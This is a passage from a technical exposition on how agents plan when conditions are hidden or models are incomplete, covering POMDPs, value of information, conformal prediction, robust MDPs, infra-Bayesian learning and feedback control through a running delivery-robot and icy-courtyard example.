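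Richens and Everitt's agent avoids this difficulty because it is told what each shift is. They argue correctly that unannounced shifts are harder to handle and so require at least as much knowledge, but that knowledge may not be enough. A robot with a perfect causal model of frost, ice and delay still can't choose the right route every day if it can't tell whether the courtyard is icy that day. Knowing how often ice forms helps it choose the route that is better on average, but only until that frequency changes without notice.

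The argument's premise is that an agent is robust, and its conclusion is that the agent has the relevant information. But a record of good performance shows robustness only to the variations that occurred during measurement, so someone assessing an agent cannot infer from that record that its model includes everything relevant.

How much the robot needs to know depends on how much regret its owners will accept. If it always goes indoors, it needs no information about ice, and it loses 4 minutes when the courtyard is dry and nothing when it is icy. To guarantee a loss of less than 3.6 minutes in both cases, it needs some sign of ice. The 1-minute check provides one and reduces the loss to 1 minute in either case. Designers who know about ice can program the check and the resulting choice as a fixed rule, which would make the robot robust to ice even if its model had no variable for it.

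## Planning with probabilities over hidden conditions

A planning program can derive a rule such as "check, then choose" on its own if its model lists the hidden conditions and what the sensors would show in each.

### Conformant and contingent plans

A *conformant plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state the agent might be in. If the goal is to deliver a parcel within 10 minutes, taking the indoor route is a conformant plan because it takes 6 minutes with or without ice, but crossing the courtyard is not, because it takes 42 minutes on an icy day.

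Some goals have no conformant plan. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) gives the example of a security robot that has to make sure a window is locked at night. The robot knows that the window is shut but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed number of flips works in both cases. The robot needs a *contingent plan*, which branches on observations. In this plan, it checks whether the window is locked and flips the lock only if it isn't.

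Bonet and Geffner (2019) describe the calculation behind such plans in *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing*. The agent's belief is the set of states it considers possible, here {unlocked, locked}. An action replaces each state in the set with every state it could lead to, and an observation removes the states that could not have produced it. Flipping the lock leaves the set unchanged, because unlocked becomes locked and locked becomes unlocked. Checking the lock leaves a single state, which makes the rest of the plan easy.

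In the planner Cassandra, Pryor and Collins made each branching point an explicit decision step. The step creates a subgoal of finding out which condition holds, and the program plans for that subgoal like any other. For example, if the robot needs a torch to see the lock, the plan will include fetching one. But Cassandra can't use probabilities and doesn't evaluate whether an outcome is worth planning for, so it would prepare for a locked door in the same way however rarely the door was locked.

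### Partially observable Markov decision processes

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds probabilities and costs. It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a set of observations, and *O*(*o*|*s*′,*a*), the probability of observing *o* when *a* has led to *s*′;
- a cost or reward for each action in each state.

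The aim is a policy with the lowest expected total cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent's belief state is *b*, then after action *a* and observation *o* the new belief is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o*|*s*′,*a*) Σₛ *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o*)

where *P*(*o*) is the total probability of the observation and makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The sum predicts the effect of the action, and the multiplication favours the states that best explain the observation.

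Suppose a robot gives ice a probability of 0.4 and then waits an hour. Ice melts within an hour half the time, and no new ice forms, so the probability falls to 0.2. A sensor by the door then reports ice. It does this 80% of the time when there is ice and 10% of the time when there isn't. The new probability is

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

If the sensor had reported no ice, the probability would have fallen to 0.04/0.76, or about 0.05.

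### Exact and approximate solutions

A policy for a POMDP specifies an action for every series of observations the agent might make. With three actions and two possible observations per step, a five-step policy involves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so there are 3³¹ (about 600 trillion) possible policies. For ten steps there are about 10⁴⁸⁸. Good algorithms discard most of these without examining them, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the general problem is PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is limited. Computer scientists therefore doubt that any algorithm can solve every case in reasonable time.

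Even tracking the belief can take too much computation. Bonet and Geffner prove that this is NP-hard when the belief is a set of possible states, and the simplest method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of states, so thirty give over a billion, and designers have a practical reason to leave variables out. Bonet and Geffner's faster method tracks small groups of variables separately, each containing only what affects one goal, precondition or observation. It never rules out a possible state, but it may fail to rule out some impossible ones.

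Many practical planners approximate the belief with a random sample of states. They simulate possible futures from those states, carry out the first action of the best plan found, and repeat from the new belief. Sampling can miss a rare condition even when the model includes it. If ice has a probability of 5% and the planner samples 20 states, there is a 36% chance that none of them contains ice. For that step, the robot plans exactly as it would if its model had no variable for ice. Designers can reduce this risk by using more samples or by making sure the sample includes rare but dangerous states.

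### The value of checking

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected result improves if it can make an observation before choosing. If the probability of ice is *p*, the robot's best average time without checking is the smaller of 2 + 40*p* minutes for crossing and 6 minutes for going indoors. If checking took no time, the robot would cross on dry days and go indoors on icy ones, for an average of 2(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 2 + 4*p* minutes.

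The value of the check is the difference between the best time without it and 2 + 4*p*. This is 36*p* minutes for *p* up to 0.1 and 4 − 4*p* minutes above that. It peaks at 3.6 minutes when *p* = 0.1 and is zero when the robot is certain either way.

The check takes 1 minute, so it is worthwhile if its value exceeds 1 minute. This gives the same range as before, from *p* = 1/36 to *p* = 3/4.

| Probability of ice | Cross | Check, then choose | Go indoors | Best choice |
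|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | Cross |
| 0.01 | 2.4 minutes | 3.04 minutes | 6 minutes | Cross |
| 0.05 | 4 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 6 minutes | Check |
| 0.8 | 34 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 6 minutes | Go indoors |

A less accurate check is worth less. At *p* = 0.05, a perfect check is worth 1.8 minutes, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 1.24 minutes. A check that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the robot would cross whatever the result. Even if the check reports ice, the probability of ice rises only to 7%, and crossing still takes less than 5 minutes on average.

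If a robot's model leaves out ice, the robot plans as if *p* were zero. Checking for ice then has no value, so the robot never checks and never gets the evidence that its model is wrong. A POMDP planner checks for ice whenever the check is worth the time, but only if its states include ice. This is the main limit of planning with probabilities, and a faster computer or a better algorithm does not remove it.

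### Replanning

An agent that replans often can correct some errors without knowing their cause. Suppose a robot's model leaves out a side wind that pushes the robot 2 cm off course every second. If the robot follows a fixed plan for a minute, it ends up 1.2 metres off course. If it measures its position and replans every second, it stays within a few centimetres of its path. This works because the error grows slowly, the sensors detect it, and the robot can undo it.

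*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports trials of a delivery robot that replanned 20 times a second among pedestrians who walked faster than its top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The robot forecast each pedestrian's path by assuming a constant speed and direction. It completed all ten trials without a collision, while the best of the other planners completed seven. The paper warns that ten trials is a small sample. A robot that collides in a quarter of its trials would still get through a set of ten without a collision about one time in eighteen.

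The same forecasting rule failed in a test with a ballbot, a robot that balances on a ball. In *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), an obstacle moved parallel to the robot's path, then turned sharply and crossed it about when the robot arrived. The robot replanned throughout, but until the obstacle turned, the rule predicted that it would stay clear of the path. The robot's footprint overlapped the obstacle by 4.1 cm.

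Replanning also leaves the model unchanged, so a robot that falls on the ice will choose to cross again the next day.

### Learning while planning

An agent can also learn the parameters of its model as it works. To allow this in a POMDP, designers can treat an unknown parameter as another hidden part of the state, so the planner accounts for what each action would reveal about it.

Suppose a courtyard is either icy every day or dry every day, and the robot gives "icy" a probability of 0.8. For a single trip, going indoors is best because it takes 6 minutes, compared with an average of 6.2 for checking the courtyard first. But one check also shows the robot what the courtyard will be like on every later day. If the courtyard is dry, which has a 20% chance, the robot saves 4 minutes on every later trip. Checking today therefore adds an average of 0.2 minutes to today's trip but saves an average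 of 0.8 minutes on each later one.

If an agent's model is missing a variable rather than a parameter, the agent fits its existing parameters to data affected by that variable. Suppose a robot whose model doesn't include ice estimates the crossing time from its last ten crossings. In the long run, its estimates average 4 minutes, which is the correct mean even though no crossing takes 4 minutes. Improving the estimate still gives the robot no reason to check for ice.

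The robot can also stop learning. Two falls in ten crossings raise its estimate to 10 minutes, so it switches to the indoor route. It then makes no more crossings, so its estimate stays at 10 minutes and it keeps going indoors long after the ice has melted.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a forecaster's past errors to put a margin around its next forecast, whatever caused those errors. For a robot among pedestrians, it works as follows:

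1. Take any program that forecasts where a pedestrian will be one second from now.
2. Collect 99 cases that played no part in building the program, and measure the distance between each forecast and the pedestrian's actual position.
3. Sort the 99 distances and take the 95th smallest, say 0.6 metres.
4. Draw a circle of that radius around the next forecast, and plan a path that avoids it.

The circle has a 95% probability of containing the pedestrian if the 99 old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (Gibbs and Candès, 2021, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*). It is no larger than the 95th smallest old error if its rank is 95 or lower. This argument does not require good forecasts, although poor forecasts produce large circles.

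Higher confidence requires more data. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal bounds on the errors of a world model learned from camera images. To limit the chance of any failure during a plan, it divides the allowed probability by the number of steps. A 5% limit over 50 steps allows 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999 past errors for the margin to be finite.

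A safety margin can cover conditions that nobody has listed. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, run plans on the real robot and record how far it strays from the path its model predicts. Slopes, worn wheels and other unmodelled effects contribute to these deviations, which are used to set the margin. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by that margin. A plan that works in this tighter space should work on the real robot with the chosen probability. In principle, the calculation has to find the largest deviation over every plan that would work in the model, but Natraj and colleagues use a limited selection of plans.

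They also stress that the guarantee is an average over planning problems and doesn't hold for each task separately. Suppose a robot without ice in its model forecasts a 2-minute courtyard crossing every day, and its designers use 99 past crossings to set a time limit that should hold 90% of the time. Because ice forms on only 5% of days, the 90th smallest error will almost certainly be zero, so the limit is 2 minutes. This limit holds on 95% of days, more than the promised 90%, but fails on every icy day.

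Exchangeability is also hard to ensure when a robot acts on its own forecasts, because its plans may take it into situations unlike those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues therefore collect the data from varied trial runs and restrict the planner to a region that resembles those data. They still have to assume that the errors during operation are exchangeable with those they collected.

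Where the assumption holds, the margins can be useful. In *Safe-Ballbot*, adding a conformal margin around the forecasts let the robot pass the turning obstacle with 0.8 cm to spare, compared with 14.1 cm for a robot given the obstacle's actual path. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applied the method to recorded human movements. People moved outside the predicted regions in 0.016% of cases. The regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those based on ISO 13855, a safety standard that assumes a maximum speed for human movement. But two of the paper's experiments left out recordings in which a body part exceeded that speed, so they did not test the method on unexpectedly fast movements.

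### Adapting the margin

If pedestrians start behaving differently, the old errors no longer indicate how large the new ones will be. Gibbs and Candès's method, *adaptive conformal inference*, adjusts the margin after every forecast. Let α be the target miss rate and α*ₜ* the rate that the method uses at step *t* to set the margin. Then

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*)

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the method adapts. A miss lowers α*ₜ*, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it slightly.

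After *T* forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γ*T*), whatever process generated the data. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the values Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the limit is 181/*T*. The miss rate is therefore at most about 28% after 1,000 forecasts and 11.8% after 10,000.

The bound needs no assumptions about the world because the method can always fall back on a region that includes everything. With these settings, 23 misses in a row push α*ₜ* below zero. The next region then includes everything, so it can't miss. This keeps the miss rate down but leaves the robot with nowhere it can safely plan to go.

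A limit on how often the regions miss does not limit the harm from a single miss. The formula counts a pedestrian one centimetre outside the region the same as one three metres outside. It also allows all the misses to occur together, for instance during a week of ice. The method widens the region only after a miss, which is too late if the first one breaks the robot.

### Tests in crowds

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *CoCoNav* that infinite regions are a practical problem. In a simulated crowd of eight pedestrians, a standard adaptive method repeatedly produced them. The planner could not find an acceptable path, and the robot reached its goal in time in only 20% of runs. With either of two methods that kept the regions bounded, the robot always reached its goal, but it came too close to someone in 20% of runs, compared with 10% for the standard method. The main comparison used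 ten trials per setting, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

They also prove a limit on how often the robot comes too close to a pedestrian. The limit is the target miss rate, plus a term that shrinks over time, plus the fraction of steps on which the robot either failed to track a relevant pedestrian or had no action that passed its safety check. If the target is 10%, tracking fails on 3% of steps, and no action passes on another 5%, the long-run limit is 18%. The theorem doesn't limit how often either failure occurs, so it offers little protection for people the cameras cannot see.

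In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) tested how well adaptive regions work when people behave in unfamiliar ways. They trained a simulated robot among 20 people and then changed how the people moved. The robot collided in 2.2% of runs in familiar crowds. The rate rose to 13% when streams of people merged in front of it, 21% when they crossed its path at high speed, and 24% when most of them sped up partway through. With an earlier method that used circular regions, the robot collided more often in all three cases, in 20% to 30% of runs.

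The regions were meant to contain people's actual positions 90% of the time. In the crossing crowd, Li and colleagues' ellipses contained them about 80% of the time on average. At one moment the ellipses contained only 74% of positions one step ahead, while the earlier method's circles contained 52%. Li and colleagues had limited the regions' size so that the robot could still move, and they acknowledge that this removes the guarantee.

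Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, object that adaptive methods control only an average over time, which doesn't make any particular moment safe. They instead widen the regions in advance, by an amount that depends on how far conditions might differ from the calibration data. To keep this amount small, they measure an indicator of the conditions, such as traffic density, and generate synthetic calibration data to match.

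They tested the approach in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten patterns of movement. The widened regions contained the obstacles close to the intended 90% of the time in all ten patterns and prevented almost all collisions. A robot that planned only once, using regions based on a single fixed set of data, collided often. Replanning prevented many of these collisions, even when the regions no longer contained the obstacles as often as intended.

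The guarantee requires a number for how far conditions might shift. Rahaman and colleagues state that this number can't be known without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from test data or from data on similar conditions. In the corridor, they could measure what had changed because they knew to look at the obstacles' sideways speed.

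## Planning against a set of possible models

A POMDP planner needs a probability for every hidden condition, and designers may not have one. Weather records might show only that ice forms on between 1% and 20% of days. The designers could pick a number from that range, or they could plan with the whole range and choose the action that does best if the true frequency is the least favourable one.

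### Robust Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a POMDP in which the agent always sees the state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey a version for uncertain probabilities. A *robust MDP* replaces the exact transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set*, a collection of transition functions *P*, any of which might be the true one. The value of a state is the highest average reward that the agent can guarantee from there:

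*V*(*s*) = maxₐ [ *R*(*s*,*a*) + minₚ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *V*(*s*′) ]

The inner minimum gives each action's value under the probabilities in the set that are least favourable to it, and the outer maximum is taken over actions to select the one with the highest such value. For a quantity to be minimised, such as minutes, the maximum and minimum are swapped. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent, "nature", then picks the probabilities.

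| Choice | Ice on 1% of days | Ice on 20% of days (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Go indoors | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Check, then choose | 3.04 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

The robot therefore checks, and its average trip takes at most 3.8 minutes for any frequency in the range.

When an action has several outcomes and each probability has its own range, a planner can find the worst-case average by first giving every outcome its lowest allowed probability. The planner then adds the remaining probability to the worst outcome up to its limit, then to the next worst, and so on. Suppose a crossing takes 42 minutes on ice (1–20% likely), 4 minutes in a crowd (10–40%) and 1.5 minutes otherwise (50–85%). The lowest probabilities add up to 61%. Of the remaining 39 points, 19 go to ice, bringing it to its limit of 20%, and 20 go to the crowd, bringing it to 30%.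 The worst-case average is 0.2 × 42 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 10.35 minutes.

Planning this way can be fast. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that its program handles models with a million states in under a minute.

### Rectangularity

That speed depends on an assumption called *rectangularity*, which means that the probabilities chosen for one state and action don't restrict those that can be chosen for another. The planner can then find the worst case for each state and action separately. Without this assumption, as Suilen and colleagues explain, even calculating the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard.

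Rectangularity misrepresents a hidden condition that stays fixed. Suppose exactly one side of the courtyard freezes each night, and the robot doesn't know which. Crossing on the clear side takes 2 minutes. If the robot starts on the icy side, it detects wheel slip and is back at the door after 1 minute. It can then cross on the clear side, so the trip takes at most 3 minutes.

A rectangular model can't represent that ice on one side rules out ice on the other. It allows the north side to be icy when the robot tries north, and the south side to be icy when the robot then tries south. Under this model, trying one side and then going indoors takes 7 minutes in the worst case, and trying both sides first takes 8. So the robot goes straight indoors, which takes 6 minutes, twice as long as necessary.

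For the same reason, the robot learns nothing from a failure. If its model gives each attempt at a door a success rate between 80% and 95%, regardless of how earlier attempts went, the robot will retry a locked door indefinitely.

A weaker form of the assumption lets nature's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The worst case then depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. Suppose the robot must commit to one side, and the probability that the north side is the icy one is between 10% and 90%. If nature sets this probability after seeing the robot's choice, the worst-case average is 2 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 minutes. If nature must set it first, the robot can toss a coin and average 22 minutes. Suilen and colleagues give an example of the same form, in which the agent can guarantee a reward of 75 if nature doesn't see its action and only 55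 if nature does.

### Hidden conditions that stay fixed

Designers who can list the possible worlds can avoid rectangularity with a *multi-environment MDP*, a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which applies throughout. The half-frozen courtyard has two environments, "north side icy" and "south side icy". In general, the best policy for such a model needs memory and random choices. Here the robot has to remember which side it has tried, and tossing a coin to choose the first side reduces the worst-case average time from 3 minutes to 2.5.

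A *robust POMDP* combines an uncertainty set with limited sensing, so the agent's belief can become a range of probabilities. Suppose a sensor at the door triggers with probability 0.9 if there is ice and 0.1 if there isn't. If the robot initially puts the probability of ice between 1% and 20% and the sensor triggers, the range becomes 8% to 69%, and the robot should check. If the sensor doesn't trigger, the range becomes 0.1% to 2.7%, and the robot can cross without checking.

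Designers of a robust POMDP must also decide whether the unknown probabilities can change while the agent is working. Suilen and colleagues report that this choice does not affect the guaranteed value in a rectangular model with visible states, but that it can when states are hidden. The least favourable probabilities for a visible state are the same on every visit, whereas with hidden states they may depend on the agent's current belief, so an opponent that can keep changing them may lower the guaranteed value further.

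Robust POMDPs are also hard to solve. No algorithm can find the best policy for every infinite-horizon POMDP, and the same is true of robust POMDPs because they include ordinary ones as a special case. Existing methods find approximate solutions, some by searching for small controllers with limited memory and others by training neural networks.

### The objection that worst-case planning is too cautious

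Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so a planner that considers only the worst wind may be too conservative.

In the courtyard example, if the designers widen the range for ice to 1–80%, the worst case for checking rises to 6.2 minutes. The robot then goes indoors every day to save 0.2 minutes in the worst case. If ice actually forms on 5% of days, this adds 2.8 minutes to the average trip.

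One remedy is to learn a smaller set from data. Suppose the robot can't check for ice, which formed on 5 of the last 100 mornings. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence range for the frequency of ice, with an upper limit of 18.6%. The worst case for crossing is then 9.4 minutes, and the robot goes indoors. With 50 icy mornings out of 1,000, the range shrinks to 0.7–9.3%, the worst case for crossing falls to 5.7 minutes, and the robot crosses. This method assumes that the mornings are independent and that the frequency stays the same, so a change in the climate can put the true frequency outside the range.

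Designers with a distribution over possible models can also require less than full robustness. Suilen and colleagues describe deriving such a distribution for a drone from historical weather data, then looking for a policy that works for at least 99% of the distribution.

Another remedy is to minimise the greatest regret instead of the worst-case time. Regret is the extra time an action takes compared with the best choice for someone who knows how often ice forms. If ice could form on anywhere from 1% to 80% of days, going indoors has a regret of up to 3.6 minutes, when ice is rare. Checking has a regret of 0.64 minutes at 1% and 0.2 minutes at 80%, and never more than 0.64 in between. A robot choosing among the three actions by this *minimax regret* rule checks, although checking has a slightly longer worst-case time than going indoors. The rule takes more computation because the planner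 needs to find the best policy for every model in the set.

Abate and colleagues keep the worst-case criterion and use the other models in the set to break ties. Suppose two corridors both take 6 minutes when crowded, but when empty, one takes 4 minutes and the other still takes 6. Their worst cases are equal, so an ordinary robust planner may pick either. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy dominates it. Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, provided that the transition probabilities in different states can vary independently.

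The algorithm first finds all the policies with the best worst-case result, then keeps those with the best result under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their results improve as the probabilities move away from the worst case.

They tested this on grids where a robot could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other's could be lower but never higher. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, tended to pick whichever option came first in the input, so it chose the better one in 85–90% of states when that was listed first and in 21–23% when it was listed second. A second run, for the most favourable probabilities, raised this to 100% and added about 10% to the computing time on the largest grids, which had 10,000 states.

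Best-effort policies do not resolve the objection in general, because they only break exact ties between worst cases. If the chance of ice is between 1% and 80%, the indoor route is 0.2 minutes better than checking in the worst case, so it remains the only candidate. Abate and colleagues propose looking next at policies whose worst case is close to the best one.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

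In these methods, the designers usually fix the uncertainty set before the agent starts work. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, lets the agent learn which of many sets applies.

The motive for this approach is that the true world is too complex to be among an agent's hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that any class of models that includes an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, since the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. A Bayesian agent whose class lacks the true model may become certain of a false one, as happened to the robot that considered only two frequencies for ice.

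Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion from physics without assuming anything about the driver. A parked car may stay still or start moving, but its acceleration is limited, so the hypothesis rules out some positions for the next second and leaves the rest open. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict its own movements and those of inanimate objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities.

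A *credal set* represents this kind of partial knowledge. It is a set of probability distributions that contains its boundary and every mixture of its members. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set over outcomes, and it is true if the actual probabilities lie in the chosen action's set on every round. These probabilities may change from round to round, even in response to the agent's earlier behaviour. More than one hypothesis may be true.

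If hypothesis *h* is true, an agent that knew it could guarantee an average reward per round of

*V*ₕ = maxₐ minₚ E[reward]

where the minimum is over the distributions *P* in the credal set for action *a*. The learner's regret over *T* rounds is *T* × *V*ₕ minus its expected total reward. For example, suppose one hypothesis is that the daily probability of ice never exceeds 5%, and another is that it never exceeds 20%. If both are true, a learner whose regret per round shrinks to zero will eventually average at most 3.2 minutes per trip. If only the second is true, the limit is 3.8 minutes.

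Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark over a more ambitious one, the best action in hindsight, because for some robust MDPs a learner's regret against the more ambitious benchmark must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

### Keeping to a plan

Worst-case planners can contradict themselves when they receive new information. Suppose a sensor beeps on half of all days, and a robot is choosing between two models of how long its trip will take.

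| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No beep | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Beep, then cross | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Beep, then go indoors | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

Before the robot knows whether the sensor will beep, the plan to cross after a beep averages 6 minutes under A and 5 under B, so its worst case is 6. The plan to go indoors after a beep averages 8 and 4, so its worst case is 8, and the robot plans to cross. Once the sensor beeps, however, the worst case is 8 minutes for crossing and 6 for going indoors, so a robot that considers only what can still happen will abandon its plan and go indoors.

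Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording the possibilities that did not happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes each element of the agent's belief as a weighted probability distribution plus a fixed offset. When an observation rules out a branch, the average value of that branch moves into the offset. Here, A has an offset of 5 minutes (half of 10) and B has an offset of 1. The totals for the two plans stay at 6 and 8, so the robot crosses as planned.

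### Regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on regret for learners of this kind. In outline, their algorithm estimates what each action leads to, and chooses actions that either earn close to the guaranteed value or produce evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses. A plain average of past outcomes can remain too optimistic when nature is free to change its behaviour, so the estimate has to be made more carefully.

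For a robust MDP with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, the regret is at most about

*H* √(*S*³*AT*)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew in proportion to *T*^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, and the old one by a factor of 4.6.

These are long-run guarantees. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than *H* per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound improves on that limit only after *S*³*A* episodes, which is 40,000 for a small problem with 20 states and 5 actions. Appel and Kosoy also state that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, and leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows only with √*T*.

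### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on bandit problems. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret can reach 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm.

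Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the second arm too. The experiment shows that a badly chosen prior can hurt an agent's performance, but not that Bayesian agents generally do worse.

In another experiment, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case. The table compares its results with those of Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

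| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior (99%) | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior (1%) | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior (1%) | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the dangerous setting, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian agent and did far better than a misinformed one. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Rare catastrophes do not reverse this result, because a catastrophe that adds 1,000 regret in 1.5% of runs averages 15 per run, well below the roughly 40 added by the infra-Bayesian agent's caution.

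The advantage therefore depends on the prior being badly wrong in a dangerous direction. Designers who have good data on how often a hazard occurs would do better to use it. The agent's regret also grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so these experiments do not demonstrate the kind of learning that Appel and Kosoy's bounds guarantee.

### Which cases a computer can solve

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm for one such learning problem. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, in any number of dimensions. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. The equations may leave some aspects of the outcome open, and nature can choose those freely.

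Roughly, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes it considers plausible for each action. It picks the action whose region has the best worst case and repeats it while tracking the average result. If the average strays too far from the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. Because the regions start too small, the learner overrates its actions at first, which leads it to try them. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and the learner never has to learn about possibilities that don't occur.

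The running time is polynomial, and the regret grows as √*T* up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak credit a language model, GPT-6 Astra, with improving their original *T*^(2/3) bound to √*T*, and they drafted the detailed proofs with help from AI systems.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a list of discrete outcomes) or letting the actions form a many-sided polytope. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard. These difficulties don't arise with a short list of separate actions, like the robot's three, because an established algorithm for bandit problems is sufficient.

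### Worlds outside the set

None of these guarantees covers a world outside the set. If the designers assume that ice forms on at most 20% of days, but in a hard winter it forms on 50%, the robot that checks averages 5 minutes per trip instead of the promised 3.8. The policy still works well in this case, but the theory didn't guarantee that it would.

An outcome missing from the model is a more serious problem. Many algorithms for robust MDPs require what Meggendorfer and colleagues call the *Constant-Support Assumption*, that the designers know which states an action can lead to and are unsure only of the probabilities. Under this assumption, the range for ice can be 1% to 20%, but not 0% to 20%. Even algorithms that don't make this assumption need a complete list of states. If "stuck in wet cement" is not on the list, no choice of probabilities will include it.

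Infra-Bayesian agents need less, because a hypothesis can be true without mentioning the missing condition. Suppose a robot's hypothesis is that the indoor route takes at most 6 minutes, whatever happens in the courtyard. If this is true, the robot can deliver within 6 minutes even if the courtyard contains ice, wet cement or something nobody has thought of. However, the hypothesis gives the robot no reason to check for ice, and it is false if a burst pipe in the corridor delays the robot beyond 6 minutes. Kosoy and Pathak's guarantee, like Appel and Kosoy's, requires at least one hypothesis in the class to be true. Designers can always meet this requirement by adding the hypothesis that anything might happen on either route, but that hypothesis guarantees no finite delivery time.

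## Robust control of systems with unmodelled dynamics

Feedback can cancel the effect of a condition that appears on nobody's list of possible models. Suppose a robot is following a line along a corridor, and something pushes it 1 cm to the right every second. The cause might be a sloping floor, a worn wheel or a draught. If *x*(*t*) is the robot's distance from the line in centimetres and *u*(*t*) is its steering correction, then

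*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *d*

where *d* = 1 is the push, which the robot does not know.

### Integral action

If the robot corrects half of its error every second (*u* = −0.5*x*), it settles 2 cm from the line. At that distance the correction is 1 cm per second, which offsets the push. The robot can't stay any closer, because a smaller error would produce a correction too small to offset the push.

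*Integral action* adds a correction based on the accumulated error. Let *S*(*t*) be the sum of all the errors so far, and let

*u*(*t*) = −0.5*x*(*t*) − 0.1*S*(*t*)

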